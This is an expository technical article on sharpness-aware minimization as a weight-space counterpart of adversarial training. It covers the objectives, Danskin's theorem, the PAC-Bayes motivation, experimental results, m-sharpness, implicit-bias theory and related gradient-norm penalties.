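# Sharpness-aware minimization as adversarial training on a network's weights

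## Two worst-case training problems: changing the inputs and changing the weights

Ordinary training minimizes a neural network's average error on the training data. Adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) aim to keep the error low even after the most damaging small change. Adversarial training makes that change to the inputs, such as the pixels of an image, while SAM makes it to the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) developed adversarial training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as a defence against people who tamper with inputs. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) developed SAM in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* to improve accuracy on ordinary new data.

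The two problems look nearly identical in form, and *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) treats them as duals. If the similarity goes beyond form, a network that tolerates changes to its weights might also tolerate changes to its inputs, and what researchers have learned about solving one problem might apply to the other.

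### Loss, gradient and curvature

A classifier takes an input x and returns a score for each class. Its weights w, often many millions of numbers, determine the scores. The loss L(w; x, y) measures how badly the network does on input x when the correct label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, converts the scores to probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of y, so the loss is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. L(w) is the average loss over the training set.

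The gradient g is the list of slopes of L(w), one per weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and gradient descent trains the network by taking many small steps against it, usually with a gradient computed on a small random batch of examples. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the weights move. For a small change v of the weights,

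L(w + v) ≈ L(w) + v·g + ½ vᵀHv.

The middle term describes the slope of the loss, and the last describes its curvature. The loss also has a gradient with respect to the input, with one component per pixel, and most attacks on classifiers start from that gradient.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that the network gets wrong. Given an input x that the network classifies correctly, a distance measure and a budget ε, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as any valid input within distance ε of x that the network puts in another class. The set of inputs within the budget is called the threat model. For images, the usual distances are the ∞-norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, and the 2-norm, the Euclidean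 length of the change.

The simplest attack under the ∞-norm, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) often starts from a random point near x and takes many smaller steps of the same kind. After each step, it moves the result back inside the budget if needed.

Clean accuracy is a network's accuracy on unaltered test inputs, and robust accuracy is its accuracy on inputs that an attack has altered within the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, and it reached 95.2% clean accuracy. Twenty steps of PGD, with a budget of 8 on the 255-point scale of pixel brightness, reduced its accuracy to 3.5%. After adversarial training, the same architecture had 45.8% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was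 about eight points lower, at 87.3%.

A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so it overestimates a network's robust accuracy. Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but it pushes the probability of the chosen class so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero and PGD can't use it to find an adversarial example. For one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient rounded to zero in almost every coordinate, and dividing the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate measurement of robust accuracy.

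Their remedy, AutoAttack, is now a standard test. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adapts its own step size, run on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm run on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores;
- FAB, another attack that uses the network's gradients;
- Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs.

Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and robust accuracy fell more than 10% below the published figure for 13 of them. A robustness claim based only on PGD therefore deserves less trust than one that holds up under AutoAttack.

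### Sharp and flat minima

A large network has many sets of weights with about the same low training loss, and Foret and colleagues start from the observation that some can generalize much better than others, meaning they perform better on data outside the training set. One long-standing idea, which Zhang and colleagues trace to work by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in the 1990s, is to prefer flat minima, where the loss stays low when the weights move a little, to sharp ones, where it climbs quickly.

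Foret and colleagues measure sharpness as the largest rise in training loss within a radius ρ of the current weights:

max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) − L(w).

For a single weight w with loss ½aw², the minimum is at w = 0, where the loss is zero whatever the value of a and the sharpness is ½aρ². With ρ = 0.1, the sharpness is 0.005 when a = 1 and 0.5 when a = 100.

Other measures of sharpness include the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the curvature in the most curved direction). Adly and Le (2026), in *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, warn that the common measures are not equivalent and may depend on the network's parametrization. They also bound the worst-case rise in the loss by ρ‖g‖ + ½βρ², where β limits how fast the gradient can change. Away from a minimum, a point can therefore count as sharp in Foret's sense because it lies on a slope,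 even without strong curvature.

### The two objectives side by side

Adversarial training solves

min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w; x + δ, y) ].

SAM solves

min over w of [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) ].

Each problem has an inner maximization, which searches for the worst change, inside an outer minimization, which trains the network. The perturbation set is the set of changes the inner search may choose from. Foret and colleagues also add a standard penalty on the size of the weights, which is not relevant to the comparison.

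Adversarial training takes the average outside the maximum, so each example gets its own δ, while SAM takes it inside L, so all examples share one v. For inputs the order makes no difference, because changing one image does not affect the loss on another, and the worst joint choice of all the δ is just the worst choice for each. For weights the order does matter. With a single weight at w = 0, a radius of 0.5, and two examples with losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², a shared change v gives an average loss of 1 + v², which is at most 1.25. If each example could have its own v, each loss could reach 2.25, and so could the average.

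Some later accounts blur this distinction. Zhang and colleagues write SAM with the maximum inside the average, as does Cevher in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. This makes SAM look closer to adversarial training than it is in the original. An intermediate version, m-sharpness, uses a separate worst v for each group of m examples. The distinction also matters in practice. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes the input problem as a "local" worst case for each example and the weight problem as a "global" one over many examples, and gives this difference as part of the case for combining the two kinds of perturbation.

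| | Adversarial training | Sharpness-aware minimization |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The inputs | The weights |
| Who shares a change | Nobody: each example has its own δ | All the examples in the loss share one v |
| How the set is measured | Distance between inputs, usually the largest change to a pixel or Euclidean length | Euclidean length of the change to the whole weight vector |
| Is there an attacker? | Yes, someone who can alter inputs after training | No: v exists only during training |
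| What it should improve | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on new, unaltered data |

The two radii are also chosen differently. The input budget ε represents how much an attacker can change an input without, say, a person noticing, so it comes from outside the training problem. Nothing outside the problem fixes ρ this way, and Foret and colleagues chose it by comparing held-out accuracy across several values. They did not design SAM with an attacker in mind, although people do tamper with stored weights.

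### Danskin's theorem

Training by gradient descent requires the gradient of the outer problem's objective, which contains a maximum. The worst perturbation changes with w, so it is not obvious how to differentiate this objective. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s shows how to do so under certain conditions.

Let S be a nonempty compact set, which for a set of perturbations means closed and bounded, and let S not depend on w. Let F(w, s) be continuous and have a gradient in w that is continuous in w and s together. Define φ(w) as the maximum of F(w, s) over s in S. Then φ has a slope in every direction h, and

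slope of φ at w along h = max over the maximizers s of h·∇F(w, s),

where ∇ is the gradient in w alone. If there is just one maximizer s*, φ has an ordinary gradient, and it equals ∇F(w, s*).

For example, suppose S contains two elements, and F is w² for one and (w − 2)² for the other. At w = 3 the values are 9 and 1. The first function is larger and stays larger for small changes in w, so the gradient of φ is the gradient of w², which is 6. At w = 1 both functions equal 1, with slopes 2 and −2. Their maximum, φ, rises at a rate of 2 in both directions, because w² increases to the right and (w − 2)² increases to the left. φ therefore has a kink at w = 1 and no gradient there.

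When S is a whole ball of perturbations, the maximizer usually changes as w changes, but this has no first-order effect on F and so adds no term to the gradient. This is because F has zero slope in every direction of s if the maximizer lies inside the ball, and zero slope along the boundary if it lies there.

The theorem requires that the perturbation set S not depend on w. Suppose the loss is w² and the perturbation v can be as large as γ|w|. For positive w, the worst-case loss is (1 + γ)²w², with slope 2(1 + γ)²w. Finding the worst v and holding it fixed while differentiating gives 2(1 + γ)w, which is too small by a factor of 1 + γ because it ignores how the limit on v changes with w. Some variants of SAM scale the perturbation set with the weights, so the plain theorem does not cover them.

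In the forms above, adversarial training and SAM each choose perturbations from a fixed set. If the loss is also smooth and the worst case is unique, Danskin's theorem justifies finding the worst perturbation, holding it fixed, and taking an ordinary gradient there, without differentiating through the search. In adversarial training, this means ordinary training on the altered inputs. In SAM, it means taking the gradient at w + v and using it to update w.

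### Ties and approximate maximizers

If the maximizer is not unique, a step against the gradient at one of the maximizers can raise the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that such a step lowers the worst-case loss at any maximizer where the gradient is not zero. They showed that the loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction. This inference fails at a kink, where the function can rise in both directions. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues published a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). The version in Cevher's slides takes F = wδ with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is φ(w) = |w|. At w = 0, every δ is a maximizer. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, and a step against it raises |w|.

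In that example, w = 0 is already the best point, so the damage is slight. It can be worse in two dimensions. Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and the loss has gradient (1, 2) at one and (1, −2) at the other. A step along (−1, −2) lowers the first loss at rate 5 but raises the second at rate 3, so the maximum goes up. A step against the other gradient also raises the maximum, although a step along (−1, 0) would lower both losses.

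Exact ties may be rare in real networks, but near ties look common. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, although the maxima were far apart. A training step of ordinary size could easily change which perturbation is worst. Latorre and colleagues based an alternative method on a corrected reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10, it was more stable than PGD training and raised robustness faster early on. PGD training still did better for networks with batch normalization and ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise). Such networks are very common, and Latorre and colleagues report that current theory cannot explain the result.

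A more basic gap is that neither method finds a true maximizer. The loss is not a concave function of the perturbation, so PGD can stop at a local maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem therefore "does not strictly apply" to adversarial training. The same is true of SAM, which takes only one or a few gradient steps because solving its inner problem exactly requires too much computation (*Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, 2026).

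*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which an approximate maximizer produces a badly wrong gradient. The example has one weight and one data point, and the loss is max(wδ, 0)², with δ between −1 and 1. At w = 1 the worst case is δ = 1, and the gradient of the worst-case loss is 2. But the slope in δ is also zero at δ = 0, the unaltered input, so a search that starts there stays there. The gradient in w is then zero, and training stops although the worst-case loss is still 1. A random start helps only if δ is positive. The same work gives a version of Danskin's theorem for losses with kinks, such as those of ReLU networks, which also needs at least one exact maximizer.

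Mądry and colleagues have a partial answer. A local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so following the gradient there should at least make progress against an attacker confined to that set. Ties aside, this is correct, but it is a weaker guarantee than the original one. Their better evidence is that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training in their experiments. For both methods, the theorem explains why the procedure is sensible to try, but people have had to establish by experiment that it works on real networks.

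### The worst small step, and the dual norm

For a very small perturbation the curvature term hardly matters, and the inner problem reduces to making v·g as large as possible within the budget. This has an exact solution for any p-norm, where the p-norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of its absolute entries:

max over ‖v‖_p ≤ ρ of v·g = ρ‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. For p = 2, the dual is the 2-norm itself, and the best v is the gradient rescaled to length ρ. For p = ∞, the dual is the 1-norm, the sum of absolute values, and the best v changes every coordinate by ρ in the direction of its slope. For p = 1, the best v changes only the coordinate with the steepest slope, by ρ in the direction of that slope. With g = (3, −4) and ρ = 0.1, the best v is (0.06, −0.08) for p = 2, (0.1, −0.1) for p = ∞ and (0, −0.1) for p = 1. These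 raise the linear approximation by 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, respectively.

FGSM applies the p = ∞ solution to the gradient with respect to the input. Foret and colleagues derive SAM's perturbation by applying the same formula to the gradient with respect to the weights, and found that p = 2 typically worked best.

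## The SAM update and what it was shown to do

### The bound behind the objective

Foret and colleagues motivate SAM with an inequality that connects the loss on the training data with the loss on new data. Let L_new(w) be the expected loss on new examples from the same source as the training set. With high probability over the choice of training set,

L_new(w) ≤ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) + h(‖w‖²/ρ²),

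where h is an increasing function. With n training examples and k weights, h is roughly √(k log(1 + ‖w‖²/ρ²) / n), leaving out smaller terms.

The proof uses PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average loss of networks drawn at random from a distribution, here w plus Gaussian noise. Foret and colleagues assume that the noise does not, on average, lower the loss on new data, which they expect to hold for a trained network but not for every w. They replace the average training loss under the noise with the maximum training loss over the ball of radius ρ around w, which contains almost all of the noisy weights. The h term comes from comparing the distribution with one centred on zero and fixed before training, so it grows with ‖w‖/ρ.

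SAM keeps the maximum but replaces h, whose exact form depends heavily on details of the proof, with the standard penalty on large weights, λ‖w‖². The bound gives no useful guarantee for a large network. For a loss between 0 and 1, a bound above 1 rules nothing out, and the right-hand side exceeds 1 whenever ‖w‖² is greater than ρ²(e^(4n/k) − 1). With k = 36 million weights, n = 50,000 training images and ρ = 0.05, the bound exceeds 1 once ‖w‖ passes about 0.004, and trained networks have far longer weight vectors than that.

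### One update

SAM solves only the linear approximation to the inner problem, where the largest rise is ρ‖g‖_q, with q given by 1/p + 1/q = 1. By Hölder's inequality, v reaches this value when each entry has the sign of the matching entry of g and a size proportional to |g_i|^(q−1). Rescaling v to length ρ gives

v_i = ρ · sign(g_i) · |g_i|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1).

For p = 2, q is also 2, and the formula reduces to v = ρg/‖g‖. Each update then runs as follows:

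1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. Compute the gradient g of the batch's loss at w.
3. Set v = ρg/‖g‖.
4. Compute the gradient of the same batch's loss at w + v.
5. Go back to w and subtract η times this second gradient, where η is the learning rate.

The perturbation v depends on w, so the exact derivative has a term containing the Hessian, but SAM leaves that term out. Each update therefore needs two gradients instead of the one used in ordinary training. The second cannot be computed until the first is finished, so each step takes about twice as long.

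The loss ½(w₁² + 100w₂²), which is flat along w₁ and steep along w₂, illustrates the effect of taking the gradient at w + v instead of w. At w = (1, 0.1), the ordinary gradient is (1, 10). With ρ = 0.05, the perturbation v is about (0.005, 0.050), and the gradient at w + v is about (1.005, 14.98). The gradient SAM uses is therefore about 50% larger along the steep direction and almost unchanged along the flat one.

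### Results on images

Foret and colleagues tested SAM mainly on image classifiers, including several that other researchers had already tuned heavily. For the CIFAR experiments, they set aside a tenth of the training data to choose ρ from six values between 0.01 and 0.5. A fixed ρ of 0.05 also worked well. Because SAM computes two gradients per update, they also trained the CIFAR baselines for twice as many epochs (passes through the training data) and reported the better of the standard and doubled runs. They repeated each experiment five times.

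The table gives test error on CIFAR-10, its hundred-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. AutoAugment varies the training data with automatically chosen image distortions, and ShakeDrop reduces overfitting by randomly disturbing layers. Each ImageNet entry is the lowest error across runs of 100, 200 and 400 epochs.

| Network and data | With SAM | Without SAM |
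|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 with AutoAugment, CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10 with AutoAugment, CIFAR-100 | 12.8% | 16.1% |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment, CIFAR-100 | 11.6% | 14.6% |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment and ShakeDrop, CIFAR-100 | 10.3% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 18.4% | 20.3% |

The gain is smallest for the PyramidNet that already used ShakeDrop, although the two 95% confidence intervals still do not overlap. The 10.3% error rate was a record for CIFAR-100 without extra data.

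The ImageNet runs also allow SAM to be compared, at roughly equal compute, with ordinary training for twice as many epochs. ResNet-50 reached 22.5% error after 100 epochs of SAM and 22.3% after 200 ordinary epochs, so SAM was no better. When both runs were twice as long, SAM reached 21.4%, while ordinary training stayed at 22.3%. For ResNet-152, SAM was already better in the shorter runs, with 19.2% error against 20.3%. SAM's advantage is thus partly that it keeps improving in long training runs, where ordinary training stops improving or overfits.

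SAM had its largest effect on data with wrong labels. When 60% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were random, a small ResNet reached 90.5% accuracy on correctly labelled test images with SAM and 48.2% without it. At 80% noise, it reached 77.9% with SAM and 26.2% without. MentorMix, a more complicated method designed for noisy labels, reached 91.3% at 60% noise and 81.0% at 80%. The choice of ρ mattered much more with noisy labels than with clean data. In a variant that retrains the network on its own predicted labels, the validation error at 60% noise was 8.7% with ρ = 0.1 but 47.1% with ρ = 0.05.

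This protection does not last indefinitely. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, also trained networks on CIFAR images with 60% label noise. SAM did noticeably better than ordinary training, but later in training it too began to fit the wrong labels, and its test error rose. SAM therefore still needs early stopping when training on noisy labels.

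Foret and colleagues also checked that SAM finds flatter minima. For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. Random perturbations of fixed length gave lower accuracy than SAM's perturbation v, so the direction of v matters.

### Smaller groups generalize better

The bound concerns one perturbation for the whole training set, but the experiments used a separate one for each part of a batch. Foret and colleagues split each batch among several processors, computed a perturbation v on each processor from its share, and averaged the resulting gradients. For CIFAR, they split each batch of 256 images over eight processors, so each perturbation was computed from 32 images.

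Computing SAM's weight perturbation separately for small groups of examples is done for speed, but it also improves the results. "Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization" reports that, for a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, smaller group sizes m tended to give lower test error. Sharpness measured over small groups also predicted the gap between training and test performance better than sharpness measured over the whole training set.

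Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared random weight perturbations with two versions of SAM on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The random perturbations helped only marginally. SAM with a single perturbation computed from the whole training set, which they call n-SAM, did not help substantially. Only SAM with a separate perturbation for each group of 128 training examples produced a substantial improvement.

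Very small groups slow SAM down. When m is smaller than the number of examples a processor handles at a time, the processor has to work through the groups one after another, as Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*. They also note that using one perturbation per processor has become the usual way to run SAM on several processors, partly because it reduces communication between them.

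The case m = 1 is the closest match to adversarial training, since each example then has its own worst perturbation. But the two problems still differ for a linear classifier. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1 and the score is w·x, so the classifier is right when y(w·x) is positive. The worst input change of Euclidean length ε lowers y(w·x) by ε‖w‖, and the worst weight change of length ρ lowers it by ρ‖x‖. Adversarial training can reduce ε‖w‖ by choosing a shorter w, but ρ‖x‖ is the same for every w.

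### Why the bound and flatness fall short

The benefit of small groups is hard to reconcile with the PAC-Bayes argument that motivated SAM. That argument starts from random noise, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that replacing the noise with a worst-case perturbation only loosens the bound. Using a separate worst case for each group loosens it further. If a tighter bound predicted better performance, SAM with groups of 128 should do worst of the three perturbation methods, but it is the only one that helps much. In *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raise a similar objection, that the bound covers perturbations in an average direction, whereas SAM uses the direction of ascent.

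Another common explanation is that SAM finds flat minima and that flat minima generalize well, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that flatter networks generalized better only in some comparisons. They measured sharpness over groups of 128 training examples in networks that all fitted the training data perfectly. Between networks trained with the same batch size, the flatter one generalized better. But a network trained with SAM in batches of 1,024 was flatter than one trained without SAM in batches of 128, and it had a higher test error (6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10, and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100).

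This can happen with a linear classifier. The worst weight change lowers y(w·x) by ρ‖x‖ whatever w is, so any two weight vectors that give the same scores on the training examples have the same sharpness at m = 1, even if they give very different scores on new examples.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested two simpler explanations for the benefit of small groups. The first was that a single gradient step solves the inner maximization more accurately for a small group. It does, but increasing the accuracy with extra steps did not noticeably improve test error. The second was that the benefit was a side effect of batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals using statistics from the current group. Small groups still helped in networks that used a normalization method that group size does not affect.

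### Which solutions SAM prefers

When many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, the training method determines which of them the network ends up with. Researchers call a method's tendency to reach some of these sets rather than others its implicit bias. Andriushchenko and Flammarion worked out SAM's implicit bias for a diagonal linear network. This network predicts β·x, where each coefficient β_j equals a_j² − b_j² and the trained weights are a and b. Because β is quadratic in these weights, the training dynamics are nonlinear even though the predictions are linear in x.

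In their problem there are far more coefficients than training examples, and only a few of the true coefficients differ from zero. Earlier work had shown that the starting size α of the trained values decides which solution gradient descent reaches. A large α leads to a solution with a small 2-norm, which spreads the weight over many coefficients. A small α leads to one with a small 1-norm, which tends to have few nonzero coefficients and so suits this problem. SAM behaves as if training had started from a smaller value,

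α · e^(−ρΔ),

where Δ is a vector with one nonnegative entry per coefficient. For n-SAM, the entries of Δ typically add up to about (d/n) ∫L, where d is the number of coefficients and ∫L is the training loss accumulated over the whole run. With a separate perturbation for each example, the sum is about d ∫L. With 100 examples and the same accumulated loss, the effect is therefore 100 times as strong. In a simulation, n-SAM did about as well as ordinary training, and SAM with m = 1 did clearly better.

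In this model, SAM's benefit comes entirely from the path the weights take during training, because the SAM objective does not distinguish good solutions from bad ones. Wherever the loss is zero on every example, each example's gradient is also zero, so the ascent step (taken here without dividing by ‖g‖) leaves the weights unchanged.

Luo and colleagues explain small groups through the disagreement between examples. Let V be the covariance matrix of the gradients of individual examples, and tr V its trace, the total variance. The squared gradient norm of a random group of m examples is on average ‖g‖² + tr V/m. For a version of SAM with v = ρg, they show that training on average follows the slope of

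L + (ρ/2)‖g‖² + (ρ/2m) tr V.

If v is computed from the whole training set, the last term vanishes. In the earlier pair of examples, with losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², the gradients at w = 0 are −2 and 2. They cancel, so n-SAM has no gradient to use. With m = 1, each example still has a gradient of size 2, and the last term equals 2ρ. Reducing the group size from 128 to 4 makes this term 32 times as large.

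For cross-entropy, V is close to the Hessian near a minimum, so penalizing tr V roughly penalizes the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. This brings flatness back into the explanation, but as total curvature over all directions rather than the worst rise in the loss over the training set. The formula is not exact for ordinary SAM, which divides by ‖g‖. The corresponding penalty for ordinary SAM is the average gradient norm of a group, which also grows as groups shrink, provided the gradients follow a suitable distribution.

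Chen and colleagues give a different account for a small ReLU network, where arguments based on the Hessian are unreliable because ReLU has a kink. Each input in their model consists of several patches, one carrying a signal that determines the label and the rest containing noise. They prove that ordinary training generalizes well only if the signal's strength grows with the fourth root of the number of dimensions, while SAM needs only a roughly constant strength. SAM can generalize from the weaker signal because it keeps the network from learning the noise early in training.

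Experiments on larger networks suggest that this account is incomplete. Andriushchenko and Flammarion started training with SAM on CIFAR-100 and then switched to ordinary training. When they switched at any point in the first 70% of epochs, the result was no better than ordinary training throughout. Using SAM only near the end improved the result significantly. SAM therefore seems to matter most late in training for these networks, at least when the labels are clean.

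### Theory from 2026

Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, ask which minima SAM can settle in without being thrown out by its own steps. For a squared loss near a minimum that fits all the data, they derive

λ_max ≤ (bΓ / 2ρη²)^(1/3),

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, b the batch size and Γ a limit on the gradient norm. Doubling ρ lowers this ceiling by about 21%, and smaller batches lower it too. In 900 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a larger ρ generally went with a smaller λ_max, as the formula predicts. Test accuracy, however, could get worse when ρ was very large. This agrees with the earlier evidence that the flattest network is not always the best one.

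*Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks* (Sun and Lin, 2026) derives a new generalization bound for wide networks with one hidden layer by limiting how much the trained network can depend on any single training example. If the data are suitably separable, the expected gap between training and test loss shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Unlike the original bound, this one does not depend explicitly on the number of weights. But the main theorem requires ρ to be at most 1/(ηT²), where η is the learning rate and T is the number of training steps. For 1,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.1, that is 0.00001, far below the usual 0.05. The theorem also allows ρ = 0, which is ordinary gradient descent, so it cannot explain why SAM does better.

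Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, also study diagonal linear networks, but with a classification loss that approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. With one layer, SAM converges to the same direction as gradient descent. With two layers and the usual 2-norm perturbation, the limiting direction is still the same if the loss goes to zero, but the weights can develop very differently during training. On a single training example with features (1, 2), gradient descent comes to rely on the larger feature, while SAM can rely on the smaller one first and shift to the larger one later. Since real training stops after a finite time, the limit alone can be a poor guide to what SAM learns. With ∞-norm perturbations, even the limit changes, and it can depend on whether each weight starts above or below ρ.

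Moon and colleagues attribute the early preference for small features to the division by ‖g‖ in SAM's perturbation. That division is probably not the main source of SAM's accuracy gains. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed it and retuned ρ, test error on CIFAR-10 was 4.15%, compared with 3.94% for standard SAM and 4.75% for ordinary training. These theories describe different losses and small models, and none yet explains SAM's results on large networks.

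### Use in language models

Recent work applies SAM to language models at several stages of training. For example, *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments on RoBERTa and a three-billion-parameter Llama model.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) use SAM during pretraining to prepare a model for changes that other people will make to its weights. Fine-tuning a model on a new task changes its weights by u and often makes it forget some of what it learned before. The gradient is small at the end of pretraining, so this change raises the original loss by about ½uᵀHu, where H is the Hessian of that loss. Lower curvature along u therefore means less forgetting.

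Researchers trained OLMo-2-1B, an open model already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens (pieces of text), on another 50 billion tokens with either SAM or the standard optimizer. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the SAM version had lost 31% less of its earlier performance than the standard version. After quantization, which reduced each weight to four bits, it had lost 40% less. In smaller models, SAM reduced forgetting even though the loss before fine-tuning was similar or slightly worse. Larger learning rates also reduced forgetting, as did a shorter final phase of lowering the learning rate. Applying SAM only late in training kept the extra computation low, and fits the earlier finding on image networks that the last epochs matter most.

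*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) reports a smaller benefit for quantization. It combines SAM's perturbations with Muon, a recent optimizer, and tests small language models at four bits per weight. The perturbations made the Muon-trained models moderately more robust, but the choice of base optimizer had a larger effect.

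## The gradient-norm penalty and the derivative that SAM drops

SAM makes two approximations. It replaces the worst perturbation in the ball with a single gradient step, and it ignores how that step changes with the weights. Far from a minimum, SAM is close to gradient descent on the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the length of the gradient. Near a minimum, the penalty shrinks but SAM's ascent step keeps its full length ρ, and the weights then behave in a way we wouldn't expect from either approximation alone.

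### The worst case to first order

Let u = g/‖g‖ be the unit vector along the gradient. To first order in ρ, the largest loss within the ball is

L(w) + ρ‖g‖.

The second term is the gradient-norm penalty. It is large on a steep slope and zero wherever the slope is zero. The derivative of ½‖g‖² is Hg, so the derivative of ‖g‖ is Hg/‖g‖, or Hu, and the penalized loss has the gradient

g + ρHu.

Nobody can store H for a large network. With 36 million weights it has more than 10¹⁵ entries. But the formula needs only the product Hu, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along u. A second gradient, taken a distance ρ away in that direction, supplies it:

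g(w + ρu) ≈ g + ρHu.

The left side is the gradient SAM uses for its update. The two sides are equal on a quadratic loss, where H is constant, and differ by a term of order ρ² on other smooth losses.

The same expansion applies to adversarial training, where the worst-case perturbation adds ε times the dual norm of the gradient with respect to the input to the loss. For a linear classifier, both penalties shrink as the classifier becomes confident in the correct label, but only the input penalty directly favors a w with a small norm.

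### Methods that penalize the gradient norm

SAM uses ρ both as the strength of the penalty and as the distance to the second gradient. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, separate the two. If the penalty is cρ‖g‖, the same approximation gives the update direction

(1 − c) g(w) + c g(w + ρu).

Setting c = 0 gives ordinary training, and c = 1 gives SAM. Values in between mix the two gradients and take as much compute as SAM. The table lists their test errors on CIFAR with basic data augmentation.

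| Network and data | Ordinary training | SAM | Penalty with tuned c |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3.53% | 2.78% | 2.52% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 18.99% | 16.53% | 16.02% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.64% | 23.16% | 22.87% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 21.97% | 21.02% | 20.53% |

The best c was usually 0.7 or 0.8. Some of the gain on CIFAR may come from extra tuning, since Zhao and colleagues first chose the best ρ for SAM and then tried nine values of c. On ImageNet they tried only two values of c, and the improvement over SAM was 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

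They also tried values outside this range. With c above 1, the gradient norm at some point dropped rapidly towards zero, and test error rose as soon as the drop began. At c = 2, the drop began at the start of training. The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, including points where the loss is high, so a strong penalty can stop training before the network has learned much. With negative c, which rewards a large gradient norm, no run converged.

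Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, studied the squared penalty ½γ‖g‖², whose gradient is γHg. They compared three ways of computing Hg:

- a forward difference, (g(w + tg) − g(w))/t, which looks a short way uphill;
- a backward difference, which looks the same distance downhill;
- double backpropagation, which differentiates the gradient computation itself and gives Hg exactly.

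In a fully connected network with N layers, an ordinary gradient takes about 3N matrix multiplications. Training with the forward difference takes about 6N, and training with double backpropagation takes about 9N. The measured gap was larger for residual networks, where the forward difference was more than twice as fast as double backpropagation.

The forward difference also gave better test accuracy than the exact computation, and it worked best with a fairly large step, t of about 0.1. A difference over a finite step averages the Hessian along the path from w to w + tg, so it reflects how the curvature changes further uphill. In a linear model with squared loss the Hessian is constant, and Karakida and colleagues show that all three methods then give the same update. In diagonal linear networks, where the Hessian does change, a forward step strengthens the bias towards solutions with few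 nonzero coefficients, while a backward step can weaken it. Generalization therefore depends on more than a small gradient norm.

The best settings for the image networks, but not for the diagonal networks, were close to t = γ, where the update has the same form as SAM's. Zhao and colleagues' best values of c also gave an update slightly different from SAM's.

The same calculation applies to flooding, a method that switches from descent to ascent whenever the training loss falls below a chosen level. Karakida and colleagues point out that an ascent step followed by a descent step moves the weights by −η(g(w + ηg) − g(w)). This is a small step against the gradient of the squared gradient norm. On CIFAR-10, flooding reduced the gradient norm once the loss had reached the chosen level.

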